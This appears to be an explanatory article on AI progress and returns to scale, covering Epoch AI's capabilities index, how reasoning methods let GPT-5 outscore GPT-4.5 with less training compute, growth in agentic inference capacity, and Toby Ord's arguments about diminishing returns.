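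Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration either. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. A single line of 6 points a year hides that change. The flat year could be partly noise, since GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130, but better data and training methods had probably begun to raise scores before developers released reasoning models.

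### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the index, and Epoch AI thinks it took less compute to train. According to Transformer, repeating the hundredfold increase in compute between earlier GPT generations would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training, twice the total training compute for Grok 4.

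OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the claim that GPT-5 used less is an inference. Epoch AI calls it very likely but gives no figure for GPT-5. To explain why GPT-5 would have used less, Epoch AI notes that until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the small post-training part became at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training part, and much cheaper.

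Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough costs. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If a developer spent the same $2 million on reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training could perform as well. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch AI estimated the saving from limited data and warns that it varies between benchmarks.

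Pairs of similar models with and without reasoning give a partial check.

| Without reasoning | ECI | With reasoning | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

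The DeepSeek pair is the most useful because both compute figures are public estimates. R1 took about 18% more compute than V3. At the Llama rates, gaining 6.6 points by scale alone would take three to seven times as much. This suggests a large saving, though somewhat less than tenfold. R1's figure may also leave out some of the compute used for its attempts at problems.

The other pairs are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* questions whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The small gain for Gemini suggests the first version of a reasoning model doesn't always improve much.

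Even if reasoning methods cut the compute needed tenfold, they might not explain all of GPT-5's lead, because raising GPT-4.5's score by 12 points through scale alone would take roughly 7 to 37 times as much compute. If GPT-5 also used less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI probably needed other improvements too, such as better data.

OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A large model takes longer on each attempt during reinforcement learning, and developers also need suitable problems and many trial runs to find good settings. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

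The final training run was only part of the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. OpenAI may have reduced the compute needed for the final run by using more on research, in which case GPT-5 is evidence against the need for bigger final runs but not against the importance of compute.

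### Compute spent on answers

Training compute also excludes inference compute, which is far higher for reasoning models. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer uses at least 20 times as much compute on the question, but its training compute is the same.

Reasoning adds to a developer's costs with every question, whereas training is paid for once. How much reasoning developers can offer depends on the chips available for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured at 8-bit precision, had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models that work through many steps, such as reading files and writing code, and keep a long record of what they have done.

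The comparison is between all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all those sold up to the same quarter of 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the finding, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the larger growth figure, 4.6. Epoch AI calculated how many requests each type of chip could serve at once if each request had 262,000 tokens of stored context and added about 1,000 new ones. At that length, a chip's memory and its connections to other chips matter as much as its arithmetic speed. By this measure, called agentic capacity, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the world's agentic capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power.

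These figures describe what the chips could do, not how much anyone used them, and they don't account for software. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the chip handled only about half the calculated amount of work. The growth rate would still be right if software fell equally short on old and new chips, but if it was less mature on the newer ones, real capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

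More capacity doesn't necessarily mean longer reasoning for each user. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so developers may have used the new chips to serve more requests. But Epoch AI also estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Training compute doesn't reflect either of these effects, though both change what people can do with AI.

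### The dispute over returns to scale

Epoch AI says that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale" and that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The Llama families and GPT-4.5 support this, since in each case a larger run gave a higher score. On this view, GPT-5 was a temporary exception, because developers had found a way to improve their models with little extra compute and used it first.

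Epoch AI expected the exception to end because post-training would come to need much more compute. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training in eight months. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. No public estimate for a 2026 model is available to test this.

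In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that returns to scale are extremely poor, because under the scaling laws halving the loss takes a million times the compute. In his account, progress has been fast because companies increased their inputs at an extraordinary rate, and each further increase is harder to afford.

Ord also doubts that scaling up reinforcement learning can sustain the pace of gains. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times more compute for each answer improved the model's score on a maths test about as much as using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. If that holds more widely, much of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers, which require extra compute every time the model is used. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays,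 Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

The disagreement is partly about which scale to use. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. At the Llama rates, ten times the compute would therefore let a model complete tasks three to eight times as long. Those returns look far better than an 11% fall in loss, but compute still has to grow faster than task length, so Ord's concern about cost remains.

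The loss figures therefore don't show that scaling has failed, though scaling can be expensive even when larger models succeed. GPT-5 is the strongest evidence against treating training compute as a measure of capability. It is weaker evidence for poor returns to scale, because OpenAI never released a GPT-4.5-sized model trained with GPT-5's methods for comparison.

### If compute growth slows

The Llama rates give a rough idea of how much a slowdown would cost if the best models used the compute.

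| Growth in the best models' training compute | ECI points a year from scale |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 5.5–10.5 |
| 2.5 times a year, the recent growth in quarterly chip sales | 3–6 |
| 1.6 times a year, the upper limit for most leading models after GPT-4 | 1.5–3 |

If scale dominates, halving the annual growth factor from 5 to 2.5 would slow capability gains from 14 points a year to roughly 9.5 to 11.5. The full effect would probably be larger, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and some efficiency gains appear only in larger runs. The slowdown might take time to appear, because developers could first give final training runs a larger share of their chips.

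If returns to scale are already weak, slower growth in pre-training compute would have little effect on progress, which would depend on better methods and longer answers. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum forecast written before that model's release, predicted that if GPT-5 couldn't do research, progress would slow towards historical rates and most gains would come from software. Progress on the ECI had not slowed in this way by June 2026. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in ten months, or about 15 points a year.

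Both sides can explain that result. Developers may have returned to much larger training runs, as Epoch AI expected, or they may have kept improving smaller models and spending more on each answer. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the training compute of the 2026 models.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow, which may soon provide some evidence about whether longer answers or larger training runs have driven most of the recent capability gains. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied the capacity of each chip by eight, but Nvidia's next design, the VR200, should multiply it by only about 2.2. If the gains came mostly from longer answers, scores should rise more slowly as capacity growth slows, unless developers get models to reason with fewer tokens. If larger training runs drove them, scores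 should depend more on whether developers can keep increasing the compute for a single run.
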